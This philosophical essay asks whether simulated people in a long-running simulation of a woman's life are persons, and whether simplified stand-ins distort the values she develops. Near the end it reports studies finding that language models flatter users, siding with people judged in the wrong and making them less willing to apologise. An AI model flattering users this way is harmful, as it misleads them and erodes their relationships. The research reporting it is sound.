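*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) summarises two views that start from relationships rather than the partner's capacities. David Gunkel wants to ask how a machine stands in relation to us instead of what it is, and Mark Coeckelbergh thinks moral status grows out of social practices. The paper's own framework, Relate, sorts people's dealings with AI into four tiers, from calculators and search engines at the bottom to systems that companies design as companions at the top, with a consistent personality and features that encourage daily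 use. The higher tiers carry more obligations because the relationship is real for the human, whether or not the system is conscious.

Mara's partner and daughter would presumably rank at the top. But the human in the relationship is a simulated Mara. If she counts because of her own inner life, the framework depends on the kind of fact it was meant to do without. If she counts because the others relate to her, her standing and theirs depend on each other. The investigators' standing doesn't depend on the simulated people, but they may know her partner only as an entry in a results file.

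Relational views also seem to give the least moral standing to figures whom nobody cares about. If a simulated bus driver can suffer, his suffering hardly matters less because he has no friends. Pasandi and Pasandi write mainly about people who become attached to chatbots, and their framework is more useful there, since nobody doubts that the user is a person.

### The newborn

Near the start of a run, Mara's daughter is a few minutes old. She has no plans, no language and no idea that other people have thoughts, so she does not meet Ward's conditions. Real newborns don't meet them either, and hardly anyone concludes that killing one is less serious than killing an adult. Ward wrote the conditions for AI systems, but a simulated newborn is arguably both an AI system and a baby.

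Newborns may matter because they can feel. A functionalist can say that a simulated baby feels too if the model is detailed enough, while Seth would deny it. But calves can also feel, and most people think a baby has a much stronger claim on us than a calf. So the capacity to feel might make the simulated newborn a moral patient without making her a person.

Rawls answered that his requirements "refer to a capacity and not to the realization of it", so children qualify because they can develop the two capacities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that others, including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, have found his treatment of such cases inadequate. One difficulty is that some people with severe intellectual disabilities will never develop the capacities. It is also unclear why potential should count for so much. A child who may one day be president does not yet have the right to command the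 army, so a being who may one day be a person may not yet have a person's rights. Still, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes the potential to perfect one's own capacities among the things that might make even an unconscious AI a moral patient.

Suppose that potential does count. The simulated baby has it even if the investigators plan to stop the run after a month. A real baby with a fatal illness doesn't matter less than a healthy one, so a baby's potential can't depend on what will actually happen to her. It must have more to do with what she would become if she went on living in normal conditions, and the simulated baby would become a girl if the machine were left on.

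How the designer built the baby matters more. In one version, her mind is a model of an infant brain that learns, and the baby who cried at night grows into the girl who lies about her homework. This baby has potential in much the same sense as a real one. In another version, the designer writes separate programs for the baby and the toddler, and swaps them while Mara is asleep. Mara doesn't notice the change, but the first program would have remained a baby for as long as it ran. If personhood depends on potential, only the baby who learns is a person, even if both babies cry in exactly the same way.

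A criterion based on potential can also count too many things as persons. A stored copy of the newborn's mind that nobody has ever run would also become a girl if someone ran it, yet it is hard to believe that every such copy is a person. A defender of potential could require that the baby's development has already begun. That would exclude the unused copy, but it would leave unclear whether the baby counts as a person when the investigators have paused the run and may never resume it.

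Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have a different worry about short lives. They are not sure that a merely momentary person is possible, since Rawls attributes the two capacities to people over a complete life. If it isn't, investigators might avoid creating persons by keeping every run very short. It is hard to accept that a briefly simulated baby would not be a person, given what we think about real babies who die young. The claim is more plausible for a shop assistant who exists only for the minute it takes to sell Mara a pram. But if the designer makes her convincing by giving her thirty years of memories and plans for the weekend, it is harder to deny that she is a person.

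Whether a simulated newborn is a person matters most for runs that the investigators abandon early, perhaps because the baby turns out to be much like one they have already studied. In a run that lasts the full twenty years, the daughter makes promises, breaks some and changes her mind about how to live. By the end she is as good a candidate for personhood as her father, whatever she was in her first week.

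### Can Mara count if her partner doesn't?

If the same machine models Mara and her partner in the same way and in equal detail, any standard based on what a being is like must treat them alike. Functionalists will say that both are conscious, and Seth will say that neither is. Similarly, either both have Rawls's two capacities or neither does. So an investigator who thinks of the simulated Mara as a woman living through twenty years, but of her partner as part of her surroundings, needs to identify a difference between them.

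The investigator might be content with "neither". A simulated storm can help forecast a real one without making anything wet, and a simulated Mara who feels nothing might still show what the real Mara would come to care about. This is possible under integrated information theory, because two systems can behave identically even if only one is conscious.

Seth's reasons for denying that the simulation has feelings, such as the fact that some neurons fire to clear waste, are also reasons to expect a digital model to behave differently from a living brain. The more a brain's workings depend on its biology, the less the investigator should trust the simulation's forecast.

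The symmetry breaks if the two models differ in a way that matters, and the theories disagree about which differences do. Kanai and Ma use a toy machine to show how the inside can matter when the outside is the same. It has two memory cells, x and y, and displays the value of x. At each step it takes an input u, which is 0 or 1, and updates both cells:

new x = old y
new y = old x, flipped if u = 1

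If x starts at 0 and y at 1, and every input is 0, the display reads 0, 1, 0, 1. If somebody jams y at 1, it reads 0, 1, 1, 1 instead. An enormous table could replace the machine by listing the correct display for every possible series of inputs. The table would give all the right answers, but it has no y to jam. A recording of the display is even more limited, because it is right only for the one series of inputs used to make it.

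Kanai and Ma argue that consciousness may depend on internal structure of this kind, which the table lacks. A partner built like the table would reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly but almost none of their inner workings. Kanai and Ma could therefore count Mara as conscious but not her partner. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would find it harder to exclude him, because they think behaviour is enough to show that someone has the two capacities.

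Making the partner somewhat less detailed than Mara may not be enough to break the symmetry. Kanai and Ma also consider models that are only approximately alike. Suppose a small change in a system's organisation changes its consciousness by at most L times as much. Then if the model's organisation differs from the man's by less than ε, its consciousness differs from his by less than L × ε. If L is small, the designer could leave out a lot of detail and still create someone very like him. Nobody knows how large L is or how to measure the two kinds of difference. But people remain conscious through fevers, minor strokes and drunkenness, which suggests that a mind can tolerate fairly large changes in how its brain works.

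If integrated information theory is right, the designer could make Mara conscious and her partner not, without simplifying either of them, by running her on hardware with the causal structure of a brain and him on an ordinary computer. Mara is also a copy of a living woman, while her partner is invented. This may give the real Mara some say in what happens to her copy, but it doesn't seem relevant to whether he is a person, since ordinary people aren't copies of anyone either.

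A designer could instead have one large AI model play the partner, the daughter and all the neighbours, hoping to leave at most one candidate for personhood. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. David Chalmers argues that someone talking to a chatbot is talking to something like a single conversation, or a character that persists across several, rather than to the underlying model. If such things can be conscious, one model could host a great many moral patients. Mara's partner and her daughter, each with their own memories and concerns, might then be two candidates even though the same model produces both.

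### Asking a machine to find the test

If people can't agree on what a person is, they could let a very capable AI work it out, but Yudkowsky thought the designers had to solve this problem themselves. When a reader asked him why, he answered that, to solve it without creating new people, the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

Suppose the investigators ask an AI for a reliable nonperson test before they start Mara's first run. The AI might try to predict what thoughtful people would conclude after a thousand years of thought, and it might model those people in detail to predict this well. Or it might build and run borderline cases to see how they work, and some of these could turn out to be persons. Either way, the AI would already need the test to search for it safely.

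Value extrapolation, which means working out what people would think if they knew more, runs into the same difficulty. It might help settle whether it is acceptable to create Mara's daughter, since that is partly a moral question. But if the extrapolation involves simulating people, the investigators would have to simulate them before finding out whether doing so is acceptable.

There may be ways around this. A mathematician can sometimes prove that a program will never stop without having to run it forever, and an AI might similarly establish something about a model without running it. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested forbidding the AI to run the suspect models but letting it reason about them abstractly. The reader noted that this reasoning would also have to pass the test, since sufficiently detailed reasoning about a person may amount to simulating one.

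The investigators could also begin with a cautious test that clears only simple programs, and use an AI limited to those programs to develop a slightly more permissive test. They could repeat this as often as they liked, provided that no test ever cleared a person by mistake. This process might eventually produce a test that can clear a convincing simulated daughter, if such a simulation can exist without being a person. But it would fail if the only way to understand the hard cases is to run one, and nobody knows whether that is so.

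Human researchers are in a better position, because they can study consciousness in people who already exist, and imagining other people does not seem to create any. One of Yudkowsky's readers did wonder about novelists, who are often advised to be cruel to their characters. He decided that this was probably all right, since the characters in a writer's head are not very detailed, but he thought an AI could probably imagine more detailed ones.

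## Could a stand-in act like a person for years without being one?

If Mara's simulated daughter might be a person, the designer could try to avoid this by building a stand-in, a secondary figure deliberately made simpler than a person. The stand-in has to behave like a real child whenever Mara is around, but its inner workings can be as unlike a child's as the designer wants.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, imagines something similar. Most of the paper is about simulations of whole civilisations, but he also considers simulations of a small group or a single individual, in which everyone else is a "shadow-person", just detailed enough to avoid suspicion. Leaving out the other people's brains would save computing power, because brains probably account for most of the computation. Bostrom cites estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain,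 whereas everything a person sees, hears and feels comes to about 10⁸ bits a second, so simulating scenery takes little computation by comparison.

Bostrom doubts that shadow-people would work, because it isn't clear to him how much computation they would save, or that anything could behave exactly like a human being without being conscious. He doesn't pursue either question, and the answers depend on how the designer builds the shadow-people.

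### A daughter made of ready-made answers

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a paper from 1981, describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation about anything. It works like this:

1. Programmers list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
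2. Someone types a sentence. The machine finds every conversation on the list that starts with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The person replies. The machine finds the conversations that start with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine always gives sensible replies, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun first. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and makes brilliant moves by copying each one's moves against the other.

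Block is writing about intelligence, but it is at least as hard to believe that looking up answers in a list produces feelings. He also thinks such a list could control a whole body. An intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only a finite number of things in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list a simulated daughter's response to every possible series of sights and sounds, including when to cry, run or slam a door.

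The list would be absurdly long. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. If Mara and her daughter talk for an hour a day for twenty years, they talk for 7,300 hours:

(10¹⁵⁰⁰)⁷³⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰'⁹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations

Storing only one reply to each thing Mara might say would halve the exponent, but that hardly helps. This isn't a problem for Block, who wants to refute a definition of intelligence and needs only a logically possible machine, but Mara's investigators need one they can build.

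Even with unlimited storage, someone would have to fill in the table. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, points out that the obvious way is to take a working model of a human brain, give it every possible series of inputs and write down what it does. This would create unimaginable numbers of people. Some would be in extreme pain, and most would go mad because their experiences would make no sense. Anything the finished table produced about consciousness would come from those people, just as the words from a mobile phone come from the person at the other end.

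To make a table for Mara's daughter, the investigators would have to put a simulated girl through every childhood Mara could give her, including the cruel ones. An ordinary run would have needed only one daughter. Programmers could avoid this by making up the answers themselves, but they could never write enough of them. Yudkowsky grants that a table picked at random that happened to behave like a human being would not be conscious, but the investigators can't count on that sort of luck.

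### Rules and a schematic brain

A rule takes much less space than a table because it covers many situations. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program was only about two hundred lines long, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

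Soul Machines, a company that makes animated digital people, has built two similar stand-ins that work very differently inside. One is a digital adult that the company can run almost entirely on rules. People write its lines in advance, along with instructions such as "if the user is angry, be worried". In trials, users often worried that they had hurt its feelings.

The other is BabyX, which simulates an eighteen-month-old baby. As its developers described it in 2021, BabyX has a realistic face and body, sees and hears the user through a camera and microphone, and runs on a simplified model of the brain. Six basic circuits produce emotions such as joy, fear and distress. For example, a certain tone of voice interests the baby and makes it smile. The circuits also change the levels of eight simulated chemicals. Cortisol speeds up the baby's heart and breathing, and norepinephrine makes its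 movements jerkier. Because the emotions compete for control, the baby's mood can change suddenly, as a real toddler's does.

BabyX also remembers events, learns to associate them with feelings, and uses its memories to predict what will happen and choose what to do. Its more complicated emotions combine simpler ones. Sulking, for example, is anger with a tendency to hold back from acting. It can attend to its own feelings and report that it likes dogs.

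A figure like BabyX might convince Mara for an afternoon but not for twenty years, because it models a child of one age and her daughter has to grow up. The designer could keep extending it, but that would mean adding things like a better memory, wider goals and a fuller sense of self. BabyX's developers already give simple versions of these as reasons why it might one day matter morally. They don't think it does yet, since its brain is much simpler than a mouse's, but they expect that further work will probably bring it level with a lower animal, perhaps a rat or mouse. They also recommend that a company ethics committee reassess it periodically.

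Unlike filling in the table, making BabyX does not seem to involve any hidden people, because its rules come from scientists and programmers who already exist. If the designer creates a person this way, that person will be the daughter herself, once she is complicated enough to grow up.

### Is acting like a child enough?

Some philosophers think the difference between BabyX and the digital adult should not matter much. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the theory that if something behaves roughly like a being whose moral standing we already accept, we have good enough reason to believe it has the same standing. Danaher can agree that what matters in the end is whether a robot feels anything, because he holds only that behaviour is the best evidence of feeling.

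The two systems are a good test of the theory because both display emotions convincingly and their developers can read the code that produces the displays. The developers conclude that the code matters, since they think the digital adult clearly has no moral standing because it has only a list of cues and responses, while BabyX at least has something like a mammal's emotional circuits. Shevlin (2021), in *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, similarly argues that an artificial system counts to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals and other beings that already count. One of his examples is a hypothetical sea slug that reacts to injury much as a more complex animal would, but through mechanisms in its skin.

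Danaher's best reply, in his response to Shevlin, *What Matters for Moral Status*, is that we also rely on behaviour to tell which mechanisms matter, so it is "behaviour all the way down". Scientists learned what regions of the brain do largely by watching how people behaved after damage to them, and could not have worked it out by looking at slices of the brain. So when BabyX's developers say that certain circuits are important for emotion, they are relying on behaviour too.

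He also mentions people born with hydrocephalus, who may lack brain structures that most people have. Some of them behave fairly normally, and it would be outrageous to deny their moral standing because of a brain scan. Machines might fake emotions, but he points out that people can cheat brain scans and lie detectors too. The best protection is to test many kinds of behaviour.

This reply is a good reason not to be too confident about BabyX's circuits, but it is a weaker reason for caution about the digital adult. Evidence that originally depended on behaviour can still correct our judgement of behaviour. People must first have checked thermometers against what felt hot and cold, but now they trust a thermometer over a numb hand. Similarly, someone who has read the digital adult's rules can explain its every worried look without supposing that it feels worried. Danaher admits something of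 a paradox, because we need behaviour to learn about minds, but we also need assumptions about minds to make sense of behaviour.

Danaher need not accept the digital adult as a person, since its behaviour would reveal the pretence to anyone who lived with it. His disagreement with Shevlin matters most when something behaves convincingly for years but seems to have the wrong internal workings, which is what Mara's designer is trying to build. If Danaher is right, a daughter who fooled Mara for twenty years would have given the investigators excellent evidence that she was a person. A daughter who failed to fool Mara might also be a person, because he treats behaviour as sufficient evidence of moral standing but doesn't claim that it is necessary. Ethical behaviourism therefore can't provide the nonperson test that Yudkowsky wanted.

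### A daughter who exists only while Mara is looking

Another way to save computing power is to simulate details only when someone might notice them. Bostrom suggests that a simulation of the physical world could leave out microscopic detail until the software, which tracks what everyone believes, detects that somebody is about to look through a microscope. If the software makes a mistake, an operator could edit the memories of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds and try again. Bostrom adds that simulators could skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time.

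Mara's daughter might then be a complete simulation of a child at breakfast and nothing at all once she leaves for school. At half past three the program makes up her day, puts the memories into her mind and starts her again. Suppose Mara spends four hours a day with each of her daughter and her partner, and two hours a week with each of 30 other people. Over twenty years this comes to:

2 × 20 × 4/24 + 30 × 2,080/8,760 ≈ 6.7 + 7.1 = 13.8 person-years

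The same figures would live for 640 person-years if the simulation never switched them off, so this design removes about 98% of the time but none of the people. If a complete simulation of a child is a person, the daughter is a person at breakfast despite the gaps in her existence, just as a girl is still a person when she wakes up from general anaesthetic.

The gaps are also hard to fill. Bostrom makes an exception for computers, which a simulation might have to keep running in full detail because people can check their results later. Parents can also check what happened to their children. For a four-year-old's day at nursery, the program might need to produce only a painting of a horse and a grazed knee. But if Mara's daughter is thirteen and her best friend has dropped her, Mara will ask what happened, read the messages and perhaps ring the other girl's mother. The program has to produce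 a story consistent with everything Mara finds, and work out how the day has changed her daughter.

The most reliable way to find out is to simulate both girls at school, but then the design saves nothing. A less accurate program could guess. If the guess turns out badly, the investigators can edit Mara's memory, but that spoils the result, because they are running the simulation to see what becomes of her mind. They can avoid this problem by rewinding the simulation and trying again, but Mara and her daughter will already have lived through the part they erase.

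To guess well, the program has to imagine what two thirteen-year-olds would say and do to each other. Novelists do much the same, which suggests letting one mind imagine everyone.

### One mind playing every part

In this design, one AI system plays the daughter, the partner and the neighbours, as an actor might play several parts. This design probably has the best chance of lasting twenty years, because the system can improvise when something unexpected happens. Language models already do something like this when they play a character in a conversation. They would be less useful for playing a newborn, who communicates mostly by crying, so the designer might start with something like BabyX and have the actor take over the role when the daughter learns to talk.

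We don't normally think that actors create people. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain why with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do by assuming that she wants order at court. He can predict it equally well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to enjoy the game and has ideas about how ruthless queens behave. Thinking about Roberta also helps him predict what she will do when she stops playing to discuss the rules, whereas thinking about the queen's wishes doesn't. Since the two players' minds explain everything, there is no need to suppose that the characters have minds too.

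If the AI actor is like Roberta, it is the only mind in the run besides Mara's. The investigators would still have to ask whether it is a person, and whether it is all right to make it pretend to be Mara's family for twenty years. But a thousand runs would involve at most a thousand such actors, instead of 32,000 secondary figures.

Keeling and Street think a language model is not like Roberta. They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is the best practical way to predict what it does. A user can often predict whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request by thinking about what the character wants. If the prediction is wrong, the user can tell from the character's answer, and two users who made the same mistake would correct it in the same way.

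This isn't true of Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, they would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, since Wilson never does anything to prove either wrong. A language-model character replies, so it isn't just something the user imagines.

Keeling and Street also deny that the character is a part the model plays. They cite evidence that, outside conversations with a user, trained models may produce machine-readable text that nobody can explain by attributing desires to the model. So, unlike Roberta, the model seems to have no personality of its own that could explain the character's behaviour. In their view, the mind belongs to the character, which exists in the conversation.

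Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that this lasting character is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that a character lasts if its later states of mind depend on its earlier ones in the right way. If a user tells a character off for being condescending, and it apologises much more readily the next time, it has that kind of continuity whichever computer produces the replies. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, who is really a series of different men. Chalmers has a similar view of chatbots.

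Mara's daughter would easily meet this standard. What she wants at fifteen would depend on what happened to her at six, and Mara would predict her behaviour by thinking about what she wants. But Keeling and Street don't try to prove that Dennett's view is right. On that view, Block's machine would seem to have a mind too, because the best practical way to predict what it will type is to ask what Aunt Bertha would think. Anyone who agrees with Block that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster should hesitate to accept that the daughter has a mind on these grounds alone.

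Keeling and Street also leave open whether characters are conscious. This matters a great deal if only conscious beings can be persons, but less if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a person may not need feelings.

The designer would like there to be no mind behind the daughter, but the argument implies that this is hard to arrange. If the model has a mind of its own, the daughter can be a role it plays, but the model may be a person. If the model has no mind, the daughter's beliefs and plans can't belong to it, and on Dennett's view they must be hers.

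Even a human actor or author may not be a safe model for the designer. The anonymous essay *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argues that novelists probably often create people and then kill them. The writer used to write fiction by keeping track of a character's emotions and beliefs and waiting to see what the character would do. The characters had very limited senses, existed only in scenes, and sometimes had to repeat a scene that hadn't gone well. But blind people are people, and a simulated human whose life had gaps and repeats would be a person too. The writer couldn't find anything essential that the characters lacked, and so has stopped imagining people in such detail.

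The argument mostly covers the missing features one at a time. A being may be a person without sight, or without a continuous life, but this doesn't show that it could lack nearly everything at once and still be a person. One commenter also objected that there is only one stream of experience when someone imagines a character. To imagine a character's fear, this commenter has to stop thinking about other things and feel something like it. A separate person in the same head would sometimes mishear, get distracted or refuse to talk. That person would also have changed after a week without attention, whereas the commenter's characters carry on from where they stopped.

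The author replies that if a conscious AI simulated you as part of its own thinking, you would still be a person. Someone with a perfect memory could also simulate a human being molecule by molecule in their head without feeling anything the simulated human felt. Both examples assume a very detailed simulation, so the commenter is probably right about most novels. An AI actor is harder to dismiss because it might work on several characters at once. If it keeps working out what the daughter is worried about while it speaks as her father, there may be more than one stream of experience.

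### From a wave to a childhood

Mara's neighbour waves from his garden and says it looks like rain. A dozen stock remarks would be enough for him, and someone could write them in an afternoon without simulating anybody. A language model playing him probably wouldn't need to simulate anybody either. Keeling and Street concede that when a model's only instruction is "You are a pirate", a pirate's mind isn't obviously the best explanation for its clichés. The same applies to a model told to be a friendly neighbour, at least for the first few conversations.

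If the stand-in chats with Mara every week for twenty years, they will have about a thousand conversations. He will have to remember her promotion, get older and occasionally be in a bad mood. A model could do this with a few pages of notes. But the longer the notes become, the more useful it is to think of him as someone with opinions and plans, though there is no week in which he obviously acquires a mind.

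The designer might try to keep Mara's neighbour simple by restricting him to small talk. Small talk won't be enough if Mara knocks on his door one night because her daughter hasn't come home. The designer could immediately replace him with a full simulation of a man of seventy, but this might create a person who remembers a long life he never had. Otherwise the investigators would have to stop the run or let Mara discover that something is badly wrong with her neighbour.

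Mara can't limit her relationship with her daughter to small talk, and at four hours a day, they will spend about 29,000 hours together. Rules and a schematic brain might be enough to simulate the daughter for the first few weeks, when she mostly sleeps, feeds and cries. By the time the daughter refuses to play the piano, she has to remember what Mara promised her last month, want to do something else more, and learn from the argument that follows. A designer may be able to build a stand-in that does all this without being a person, but nobody yet has a test that could show that it isn't one.

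## Do crude stand-ins distort what someone comes to value?

To avoid creating a second person, the designer might give Mara a daughter so simple that nobody who read the daughter's code would consider her a person. The daughter cries, talks and goes to school, and Mara believes she is real, but she lacks some of what makes a real child difficult to live with. When the investigators examine Mara's values after twenty years, they may learn only how living with a stand-in shaped them, not how raising a real child would have.

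A stand-in's inner workings can affect Mara only through what it says and does, so one that behaved exactly like a real child would shape her values just as a real child would. But a simple mechanism will probably behave unlike a real child somewhere in their 29,000 hours together, and the effect on Mara will depend on where the difference appears.

### What a simpler daughter might leave out

Here are seven things a stand-in might lack, with a guess at how Mara would turn out differently without each of them:

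| The stand-in lacks | Mara never has to | At fifty, she might |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of its own | Give up sleep, money or plans for someone else | Rank her own projects higher |
| Refusal | Compromise, or lose an argument | Care more about obedience and being right |
| Growth | Let go of a child who needs her less each year | Value being needed over her child's independence |
| Memory | Live with having broken a promise | Take promises lightly |
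| Surprise | Love someone she would not have designed | Want people to turn out as she planned |
| The ability to be hurt | Notice harm she has done and make up for it | Be less careful of other people's feelings |
| The ability to leave | Earn the relationship | Take loyalty for granted |

Here, saying that the daughter can be hurt means only that she shows hurt convincingly and behaves differently afterwards, since Mara has no access to anything else.

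Several of these guesses could even have the direction of the effect wrong. A mother who never loses an argument may become high-handed, or she may have more patience left for everyone else. The missing features can also interact. A daughter who can refuse but can't remember will slam her door at night and come down to breakfast as if nothing had happened, which might teach Mara that quarrels have no consequences.

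### Why more runs would not correct the error

A toy model shows why this kind of error is hard to get rid of. Let w be the weight Mara gives to another person's needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let r be what the other person's responses teach her. Each year, w moves a tenth of the way towards r:

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.1(r − w(t))

All the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them. Mara starts at 0.2. A real child, who needs a lot, teaches 0.8, while a stand-in that rarely needs anything teaches 0.5.

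| Years | w with a real child | w with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

After a year the two versions of Mara are almost the same, so a short trial of the stand-in would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose she would turn down a promotion for her child's sake once w passes 0.5. With a real child that happens in the seventh year, but with the stand-in it never happens, however long the run lasts.

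Real childhoods have good and bad years, so let r also vary at random from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Most of this variation cancels out, so the final value of w has a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across runs, and the average of a hundred runs has a standard error of about 0.005. The investigators would then be very confident in a figure that is 0.26 too low.

Bathroom scales can go wrong in the same two ways. If the needle wobbles, you can weigh yourself several times and take the average. If the scales always read two kilos light, the average will too. Yudkowsky worried about such "systematic biases" in 2004. You can correct the scales if you know how far out they are. But to correct Mara's result, the investigators would have to know what a real child would have taught her, which is what they built the simulation to find out.

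Some stand-ins would leave Mara's values unchanged because they agree with whatever she already thinks. In the model, r then equals w, so the bracket is zero and her values at fifty are the same as at thirty. The investigators might conclude that motherhood would not change her. If a daughter's responses were half flattery and half those of a real child, w would approach 0.8 at half the speed, reaching only 0.58 after twenty years and 0.72 after forty. A longer run would therefore help in this case, but not with the stand-in that teaches 0.5.

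The model leaves out a great deal. It reduces a person's values to a single number and doesn't account for how a real child's behaviour depends on the way her parents treat her. A girl whose mother ignores her may stop asking for things, which would lower r and make her mother even more selfish.

### A weekend with a doll

Schools in many countries have given teenagers a stand-in baby to look after, hoping that a few nights of broken sleep would discourage early pregnancy. Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, tested one of these programmes in Perth, Western Australia. They randomly assigned 57 schools to either the programme or ordinary health lessons and enrolled girls aged 13 to 15, with 1,267 in the programme schools and 1,567 in the others. They then used hospital and abortion-clinic records to follow the girls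 until the age of 20.

The doll imitated the sleeping and feeding of a six-week-old. It cried about as often, as loudly and for as long as real infants do, according to *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* (Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, 2010). The girl caring for it had to work out whether it wanted feeding, changing, burping or rocking, and it also cried if she handled it roughly or let its head fall back. It responded only to the girl wearing the right bracelet, so she couldn't hand it to her mother. Each girl looked after one for 64 hours, from Friday afternoon to Monday morning.

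By the age of 20, 17% of the girls in the programme had been pregnant, compared with 11% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Brinkman and colleagues estimated that girls in the programme had 1.36 times the risk of pregnancy (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67).

The people who ran the programme had expected the opposite. Their idea of what a crying doll would teach was plausible but apparently wrong. They had reasoned much as we did in the table of missing features, which is discouraging for anyone who thinks they can predict how a simplified daughter would bias Mara and adjust the result accordingly.

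The doll may not have caused the extra pregnancies, however. Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019), in *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that the researchers recruited girls after assigning the schools, so the girls knew whether they would get a doll before they agreed to take part. In the programme schools 58% of those invited joined, compared with 45% in the ordinary schools, and the doll was part of the attraction. Girls who already liked the idea of a baby may have been especially keen to join. The two groups also differed on six of the ten background characteristics that Bolzern and colleagues compared, by more than chance would easily explain. Girls in the ordinary schools were better off, for example, and more often lived with both parents.

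The researchers had noticed some of these differences. In The Lancet's press release for the trial, *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely to become pregnant* (2016), they said that adjusting for social background and education did not change the finding. But they had not planned to adjust for how much a girl already wanted a baby. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the doll prevents pregnancies and only weak evidence that it causes them.

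If the doll did make pregnancy more likely, it could have done so in at least two ways. In *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, Barclay (2016) reports suggestions that some girls thought a real baby would be easier than the doll and that others enjoyed the attention. That attention came from friends and relatives, so even a perfectly simulated baby might mislead Mara if the stand-in neighbours made too much fuss of it.

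A pregnancy is also a poor measure of what someone values, since many of these girls did not want one. The Conversation reports that 54% of those who became pregnant in the programme group had an abortion, compared with 60% of the others. With only 378 pregnancies, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is weak evidence that the doll made motherhood more appealing. The girls also received lessons, a workbook and a video about teenage mothers, so the trial can't isolate the doll's own effect. And no group looked after a real baby, so the trial can't show that the girls learned anything different from the doll than they would have from a baby.

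In the trial, nurses set every doll to the same schedule to keep the programme uniform, so every girl had the same baby. That is sensible in a trial, but if Mara's simulated daughter had the same temperament in every run, the runs would have similar results. Yudkowsky's spread would then look small only because the designer had imagined a single child, and the investigators might mistake this for evidence that Mara would turn out the same whatever child she had.

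### A partner who always takes her side

Language models are the obvious choice to play the partner, the neighbours and the older daughter, but many agree with people too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. The models approved of what people had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Other users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

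Cheng and colleagues then tested how this agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Flattery made people less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the real ones. It also made them more certain they had been right. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

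Suppose Mara shouts at her daughter over a spilt drink and tells her partner about it that evening. A real partner might say she had been too hard on the girl. The stand-in says anyone would have lost their temper, so Mara doesn't apologise. After several hundred evenings like this, she may have a different idea of what parents owe their children, even if the designer has modelled the daughter perfectly.

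These experiments may exaggerate how much flattery would change her. Each participant encountered the replies only once, and the alternative to flattery was disapproval. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and its main study lasted three weeks, which makes it closer to a trial of an artificial companion. Most of the 1,364 participants had twelve conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

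Satisfaction seems to have dropped because participants compared other people with the chatbot. The neutral group felt that other people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap accounted for a good part of the drop. This is a problem for a designer who hopes to save effort by combining a detailed daughter with simple neighbours. If the man next door always understands Mara at once, her daughter may seem like harder work by comparison, and Mara may value her daughter's company less.

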